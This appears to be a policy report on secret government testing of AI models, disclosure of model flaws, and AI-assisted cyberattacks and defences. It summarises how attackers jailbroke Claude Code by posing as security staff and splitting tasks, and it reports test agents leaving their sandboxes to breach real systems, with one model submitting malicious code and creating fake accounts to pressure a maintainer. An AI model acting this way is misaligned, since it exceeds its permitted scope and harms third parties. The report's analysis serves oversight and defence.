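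Secrecy has technical advantages too. A report that explained how a model got into a hospital's network would help attackers. Publishing the benchmark's tasks would also make them unreliable as a test, because they would soon end up in training data and a model might then score well by reproducing memorized solutions.

However, the Congressional Research Service points out that storing sensitive details of every leading model in government systems creates an attractive target. The NSA probably protects such details better than the Commerce Department would, though it has lost important secrets before.

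### The trouble with results that nobody can check

Warner's remark also illustrates the main argument against secret testing. It spread widely online, and the correction reached the public through a journalist's social media post. Neither version included how much access Mythos had at the start, whether anyone was defending the networks, or what counted as breaking in. A break-in is far less alarming if the model starts with an administrator's password and meets no resistance than if it starts outside the network with no access. If the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the NSA can misunderstand a result, less informed people are unlikely to interpret it correctly.

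Errors inside the programme may also go uncorrected for longer. The NSA's director decides which models are covered under a standard his own agency helped to write. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. For example, a broken benchmark task that no model can finish could make every model look safer than it is.

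Congress's intelligence committees can still demand classified briefings, and judges can order the release of documents. But CAISI had not resumed publishing by November, despite requests from members of Congress that began in June, and Protect Democracy is still trying to get the rules. Control is also moving towards the intelligence agencies. The president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, which has 120 days to recommend what the federal government's role should be (Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

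The NSA's own hacking creates a more specific problem. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. He has set up a joint task force to put commercial models on their most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. About six Anthropic engineers have worked at the NSA to help it use Mythos, though nobody has confirmed that the agency uses the model in attacks (Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026)). The New York Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

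Suppose the NSA discovers a sentence that makes a popular model reveal the documents it has just read. If the NSA told the developer, the developer could weaken or block the trick. But if a foreign ministry's AI assistant used the same model, the NSA would have a reason to say nothing, which would leave American agencies using that model exposed. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done this, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had, because the test results are secret.

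### How governments decide whether to disclose a flaw

Intelligence agencies faced the same choice over ordinary software long before language models. The best-known cautionary example is a Windows flaw that the NSA kept secret for years and used for spying. Hackers obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published the tool in April 2017. A month later the WannaCry attack, which Britain and the United States blamed on North Korea, used the flaw to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in England. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

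The American procedure is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the White House published its charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a board of about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security, the CIA and the NSA. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely somebody else is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how useful it would be for spying. If members can't agree, they vote, and a department that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council. Every year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret. The charter treats disclosure as the right choice in the vast majority of cases. In its first public count, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, but it didn't say how many it had kept secret.

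GCHQ described Britain's version, the Equities Process, in November 2018. It also presumes that the agency will disclose a flaw. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, considers each flaw and passes difficult cases to a more senior board. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees the process, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, can review how it works. Most of the decision stays inside GCHQ, whereas the United States gives civilian departments a vote.

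In principle, both procedures suit the flaws that a model finds in ordinary software, but a capable model could find flaws much faster than a committee can discuss them. Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury to confirm software flaws and organise the fixes, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The order doesn't say whether a flaw found during the NSA's testing of a model should go to the clearinghouse or to the equities board.

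Weaknesses in the models themselves fit less well, because the American charter excludes the misuse of a product's available features. A backdoor would probably still count as a flaw, but an agency could avoid ever submitting a jailbreak by arguing that it is only an unusual use of the text box.

The benefits of disclosure are also harder to estimate. A software company can usually remove a bug completely, whereas a developer who learns of a jailbreak may only be able to make it less reliable. But if the developer runs the model on its own servers, one change protects every customer, as Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak did. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish a better version but can't alter the copies people already have. If the same trick works on models from four companies, the agency has to tell all four, because a repair by the first may alert attackers to try the others.

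The case for disclosing most model weaknesses is still strong. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, so a foreign team could probably find a similar one, and the NSA's advantage might not last long. The government's assistants also run on the same few commercial models as everyone else's. A sensible rule would be to tell the developer promptly about any serious weakness in a model that public bodies use, and to review every exception. GSA should take part in those reviews because it runs USAi and would deal with the consequences, but the charter doesn't list it as a member of the board.

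### Could the NSA publish part of its results?

On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked for a compromise in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd called the NSA's expertise critical for dealing with dangerous models, but he wanted CAISI to keep working alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open results help other researchers, and that American companies had learned from them about the weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

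Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's wording is ambiguous, and it may let the director decide only which models are covered. If Budd is right, publication depends heavily on the NSA, the agency with the strongest habit of secrecy.

Whether partial publication is safe depends on what the report contains.

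| Part of a test report | Who would benefit from reading it | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, date and testers | Buyers, who can check that the result applies to their version | Very low |
| Starting access, active safeguards, time and money spent | Anyone trying to interpret the result | Low |
| Success rate for each broad type of attack | Buyers and developers, but also attackers looking for a weak area | Moderate until the developer has responded |
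| Benchmark tasks and working attacks | The developer | High |

The first two rows would have prevented most of the confusion over Warner's remark. They would also help a ministry see that a test of hacking ability has nothing to do with its chatbot. The third row needs more care. Delaying it by a few months would give the developer time to act.

AISI already works roughly like this. It published how long an expert needed to break the safeguards of two systems, but not the attacks themselves. Those times help a buyer far more than an attacker. Details of its GOV.UK Chat test are missing, which is a reason to set a minimum standard for what gets published rather than to publish nothing.

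The NSA tried partial disclosure in December 2026, with mixed results. According to VandeHei, at least three AI companies had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared that China would steal it, and the matter stayed secret for months. On 2 December the NSA warned the public that unspecified AI discoveries were a "significant threat" to some encryption systems, and urged organisations to move to newer standards.

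Some organisations acted without the details. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, moved his company's deadline for the change from 2029 to 2027, though he had received a briefing that most readers of the warning had not (WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*). In a second statement, the NSA and two other bodies said that recent advances were not an immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders had so little information that they found it hard to tell how worried they should be, and some cryptographers guessed that officials were hiding a more serious discovery (The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic explained that their researchers had found weaknesses in some current encryption but that the newer standards were unaffected. If the NSA had said this in its first warning, it would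 have prevented much of the confusion with little obvious risk to security.

Organisations that would have switched sooner also lost some protection during the months of silence, since adversaries, according to the NSA itself, are collecting encrypted information now to read later. But an earlier warning might have shown China which kind of mathematics to pursue. It is hard to say which risk was greater, but a fixed date for reconsidering the secrecy would at least have forced officials to compare them.

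Partial publication still can't show that the published numbers are right. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes that federally funded research centres, which have cleared staff and secure buildings, assess the NSA's standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so that a rural hospital or a small bank would know how to qualify. Adding assessors would take time, and access lasts at most 30 days, but they could examine the benchmark before a model arrived.

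The research centres proposed as assessors don't depend on AI companies for money, but the Pentagon funds all four of the proposal's examples, and the NSA itself sponsors one of them, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. CAISI would be more independent of the NSA's testers, though perhaps not of the White House. Its agreements already allow classified testing, so it could repeat a sample of the NSA's tests and publish how often the two agencies got the same result.

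## AI in attacks on government systems and in their defence

An attacker who breaks into the network behind a ministry's AI assistant may reach the ministry's files, and the logs of what people typed, without having to get past the assistant's guardrails. In some break-ins of this kind, attackers now use language models for much of the work. Governments also use language models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

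### The Claude Code campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. The users were trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* (2025). Anthropic didn't name the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether any government agency was breached.

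Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the attackers first had to jailbreak it. They claimed to be employees of a legitimate security company and split the job into small steps that looked like routine testing. Claude then scanned networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected login details and organised the stolen data, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

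That percentage measures effort and doesn't account for how important each task was. People still made the main decisions, and choosing a target may take a minute but matter more than a day of scanning. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords. This is less of a problem for an attacker than for most users, since an attacker whose password fails can usually just try another.

Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind the campaign, but no independent agency had confirmed this when Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* appeared. China's embassy called the claim "unfounded speculation". Anthropic could see the attackers' accounts and what they asked Claude to do, which is more than most victims see, but it didn't publish enough for anyone else to check its conclusion.

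Around the start of 2026, an attacker used Claude to help steal tax and voter data from several Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, the Israeli company that reported the breach, didn't link the unknown attacker to any government, so the breach shouldn't count as a state-linked attack on current evidence.

### Artex and the American agencies

On 4 December 2026, the New York Times reported that China-linked hackers had probably used an AI tool, Artex, in recent break-ins at American agencies. Artex is an "agentic offensive framework", software that connects a language model to hacking tools. According to Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, a person types in a target and a goal, and the software plans the attack, retries when blocked, and moves through the network along several paths at once. The FBI has described intrusions in which attackers gained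 privileged access in under three hours.

A Chinese engineer released Artex in summer 2026 to help organisations test their defences, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. Its code is open, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. Traces of Artex on a server are therefore weak evidence of who broke in, and the engineer's nationality does not help identify the attacker.

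Officials made different claims about each system, but headlines tended to blur the differences. Officials were quite confident that China-affiliated hackers had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that The Times linked Artex to suspected intrusions at the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. An official told the Associated Press that the CIA incident involved no classified information. Investigators hadn't established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive from any of the systems.

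No American government official has made the accusation on the record. The FBI's public alert about Artex, issued on 13 November, does not mention these break-ins. Microsoft has reported that a China-aligned group used Artex against hundreds of organisations, but no public evidence shows that the same group carried out these break-ins. China denied involvement. President Trump responded, "We spy on China, they spy on us", which played the matter down without confirming it.

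### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "the speed and nature of the activity" made him think attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in November, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. Speed alone suggests automation, but not necessarily AI, because scanning software was fast long before language models. The nature of the activity may be better evidence, but the government hasn't described it.

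The government hasn't identified the tools either, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating Burnham's assessment as a finished forensic finding. It is therefore unknown what the AI did and what people did. As of early December, the government had not said who was responsible, so there is no public basis for calling the attack state-linked.

Benefit payments continued, but the disruption was serious. TRT Haber reported that many online services were still down on the fifth day. DWP later restored the online platform for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, but warned that access might be intermittent. It said restoring services too quickly could create a much bigger risk. An attacker can evidently cause days of trouble for claimants without reaching the payment system, because the department has to shut services down until it knows they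 are safe.

### Old weaknesses, found faster

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI agent frameworks against American federal, state and local bodies. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that the agency gave no total and named no victims. CISA found that the frameworks use the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before. They let attackers try more targets, and more ways into each.

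Taiwan has disclosed more detail about such attacks than most governments. In July 2026, near-autonomous AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and stole more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Tenable sells security products, but it says Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack.

Google's security researchers also see hackers using AI for other parts of their work. Google Threat Intelligence Group subtitled its September report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), "From Prompting to Autonomy". In *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported Google's November findings on the intrusion. Chinese and North Korean hackers also used AI to pose as recruiters, spread through networks and analyse stolen information. The analysis may matter most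 to an intelligence service, because a spy who steals a million documents needs someone to read them, and a model can do that without any skill at hacking.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, doesn't think AI has created new kinds of attack. He blames weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long", according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The NCSC's annual figures fit this view. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a flaw in a remote-access service (ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*).

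### AISI's hardest simulated network

Real incidents provide little evidence of how far a model can get in an attack without human help. AISI tries to measure this with simulated networks. It publishes enough for outsiders to debate the results, whereas the NSA's benchmark is classified.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional research company, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the network's designers planted no route for the models to find. A model had first completed an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

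The models had to obtain the hash, or scrambled form, of an administrator's password in the research part of the network, and received no guidance beyond this goal. They formed theories about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools.

| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
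| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50. At the median price, a group could attack 30 networks like this one for about $5,000. With 12 successes out of 12, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, but even that is very high for an attacker who can try again. The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to other networks, because all the runs used the same one.

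Several conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists disabled safeguards, no security staff watching for intruders, and a Windows protection for stored passwords that AISI had to switch off. A misconfigured router also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They had no login details, but they could reach protected systems without first breaking through the outer ones. The test therefore shows much more about what these models can do once inside a network than about how easily they would get in.

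Other conditions made the test harder than real life. The network had no forgotten old systems and no employees to trick. The NCSC thinks the network may have been more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI believes the models can probably do more than they showed.

The lack of staff watching the network is probably the most important limit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside security company Irregular, reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required evading detection, its success rate was only 52%, against 51% for the older model. It also failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. If those results carry over to real networks, models have become better at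 breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection.

### The NCSC's advice

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

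He advises taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, repairing flaws within hours instead of days, watching for intruders continuously, and retiring old systems that nobody can patch or monitor. He also recommends passkeys, tested backups and rehearsals for an attack, and acknowledges that none of this advice is new.

The NCSC's earlier guidance on tools like Artex adds measures that exploit the attackers' habits. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes limits on how many requests an account can make, error messages that reveal nothing useful, and tripwires, such as a fake password in a place where no legitimate user would look. A careful human intruder might leave the password alone, but an agent that tries everything is likely to use it and alert the owner. Tripwires would also help the owners of AI assistants,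 since a fake case file that no official has reason to open would expose a hijacked assistant as well as an intruder.

### Searching government code for flaws

Governments can use the same models on their own systems. In June 2026, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* described a month-long pilot in which teams from nine British government organisations met weekly to search public code for weaknesses. Most new government code is public by default, including much of GOV.UK Chat's, so teams could send it to an AI company with little extra review.

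The Centre gave the teams access to frontier models and let them design their own methods. One team used six agents in sequence, each challenging the previous one's conclusions. One agent downgraded a supposed flaw after finding that a backup mechanism already dealt with it. A person then checked every line before reporting anything. Another team ran conventional scanning tools first and gave the results to a model as leads. The model read the code, looked for ways to combine small weaknesses into a serious attack, and then checked whether the attack was feasible.

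The teams reported 407 findings. The models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, but this leaves out the time people spent setting up the searches and checking the results. Some of the weaknesses were critical and would have let an attacker bypass a login or run programs on a government machine. The Centre found no sign that anyone had exploited any of them.

One flaw was in an automated process for testing and publishing changes to the code of a major digital service. A stranger could comment on a proposed change, and the process would insert part of that comment into a command and run it. This might have let an attacker steal passwords and alter the service's code. It is an older type of injection flaw and, unlike prompt injection, has a reliable fix.

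Models also produce false findings, which the Centre says it controlled through narrow tasks and human review. It does not say how many there were, and some of the 407 were real weaknesses that other safeguards already covered. The number matters because checking false findings takes up scarce staff time. If a model reported 2,000 possible flaws and an expert needed 30 minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 1,000 hours, or more than half a year's work for one person. If 400 of the flaws were real, 800 of those hours would go on false alarms.

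A confirmed flaw still has to go through the ordinary repair process. Someone has to find out who owns the system, write a change that doesn't break anything else, test it and install it, perhaps while thousands of people are using the service. If models find 100 real flaws a week and staff can repair 60, 400 remain open after ten weeks. A list of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to anyone who stole it. The Centre concluded that carefully designed searches mattered more than which model the teams used, so buying a better model probably won't solve the problem.

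The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. In a two-week exercise on a test version of its own research platform, frontier models helped staff find and fix several real problems, including one that let malicious users impersonate others.

### What the official figures measure

Ministers and journalists have quoted three figures for Britain's progress, and it is easy to mistake them for results of a single programme.

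| Figure | Where it comes from | What to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Over 400 flaws | The hackathons on public code | The exact number of findings was 407, some of them already covered by other safeguards |
| Over 1,000 vulnerabilities | Two pilot schemes that used frontier AI across government systems | The hackathons may be one of the two, so the figures shouldn't be added together |
| Repair time cut from 50 days to eight | A central service that monitors government systems for weaknesses | It measures how fast staff repair flaws, not how well AI finds them |

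The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the repair times in a speech on 12 October, and Infosecurity Magazine reported them alongside the hackathons. The magazine also wrote that departments had patched the 400 flaws. The Centre claims only that departments repaired all the critical weaknesses and gave priority to the serious ones that attackers could use. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* gives the figure of 1,000 and describes the schemes as helping to "identify and fix" the vulnerabilities.

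The cut in repair time may be the most valuable of the three results, because a department that repairs flaws in eight days instead of 50 gives attackers far fewer to find. An eight-day repair that starts only when an attack begins will still be too late, since an intruder with a tool like Artex can sometimes gain privileged access in under three hours.

### Tests that reached real systems

In several 2026 incidents, models broke into real systems during tests. ITPro reported that OpenAI admitted a combination of its models had breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and reached the site's production database. Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving Claude. It said in its September assessment that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings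 were real.

UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* lists Australia's health ministry and American government portals among the real targets of AI agents that had left their test environments. Neal Swaelens, the head of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that it took months to detect and disclose an OpenAI agent's activity in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

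In July, during an AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, reports that no harm resulted. When the researchers later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. A warning in the prompt is evidently not a safe substitute for cutting the model's internet connection.

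These incidents make attribution harder. If officials find an intruder in a health ministry's network that works fast, tries many methods and leaves no ransom demand, they might reasonably suspect a foreign intelligence service, even if the intruder is an American company's model in a badly configured test. The company's logs could show where the intrusion came from, but only if the company notices what its model did and tells the ministry. A hostile state could also claim that its own attack was a test that went wrong.

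Requiring AI developers to report such incidents promptly would help, because they hold the best evidence. Britain is considering rules on incident reporting, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro that they might apply only to the victims. In that case, an incident could go unreported because the ministry affected hadn't detected the model.

The incidents also show how to test more safely. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for real-time oversight and said that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. Isolating the test from the internet is better still, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that AISI did this for Zero Energy. The router mistake in that test gave the models an easier start, but a similar mistake on a connected network could have let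 them attack a third party.

During a test, testers can isolate a staff assistant without switching off its email by connecting it to a dummy mail server that accepts every message and delivers none. A successful attack then shows up in the logs without reaching anyone.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have some advantages. They can search their code before releasing it, and they can search private code that attackers can't see, as the second phase of the British pilot will do. Fixing a flaw can also stop every attack that relies on it. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser with the help of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, after finding 22 in an earlier version with an older model. Its chief technology officer said that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'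 for UK cyber security*.

Firefox is an unusually favourable case, however, because Mozilla owns the code and can send a repair to its users within days. A benefits department may depend on a 20-year-old system whose supplier no longer exists. If a model found 271 flaws in that system, the department might be unable to fix most of them. Attackers and defenders can search public code equally well, but an attacker needs only one flaw and doesn't have to repair anything.

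Attackers will also soon have strong models without safeguards. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so an open-weight model with similar hacking skills could appear between mid-March and mid-May 2027. The NCSC is less specific and says this will probably happen during 2027. A developer that catches a state-linked group using its model, as Anthropic did in 2025, can close the group's accounts, but it cannot do this to a group that runs the model on its own computers.

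Small public bodies may lose the most. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets. AI agents can examine everyone's forgotten websites and old code. A foreign intelligence service that would never have assigned a person to attack a district council can now have software try to break in overnight and, if it succeeds, use the council's trusted email accounts to approach a ministry.

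Roth proposes removing every feature and connection that people don't need. He doubts that faster alarms alone will be enough, because an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a system offline may take an hour. CISA suggests deciding in advance which systems staff may disconnect, and who has the authority.

Under Cyber Shield, the NCSC's longer-term plan, some AI agents would search for weaknesses and others would defend networks during an attack. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea, but warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. Even a justified shutdown causes disruption, as the days without online benefit services showed. An agent that disconnected systems at every false alarm would cause the disruption an attacker wants, and attackers might learn to trigger it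 deliberately.

Attackers will probably gain more from AI than defenders through 2027, at least against public bodies that have old systems and are slow to repair them. Consistent with this, the NCSC considers it highly likely that a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware by 2028. After 2027, defenders could do better wherever they can repair software as quickly as models find flaws in it. Government departments are likely to reach that point later than companies like Mozilla, and may have to replace some of their oldest systems first.

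This judgement depends partly on attackers remaining easy to detect. Current attack frameworks trade stealth for speed, so tripwires and watchful staff can still catch many attacks. If the next models are as good at avoiding detection as at breaking in, defenders will lose one of their best advantages before most of the repairs are finished.
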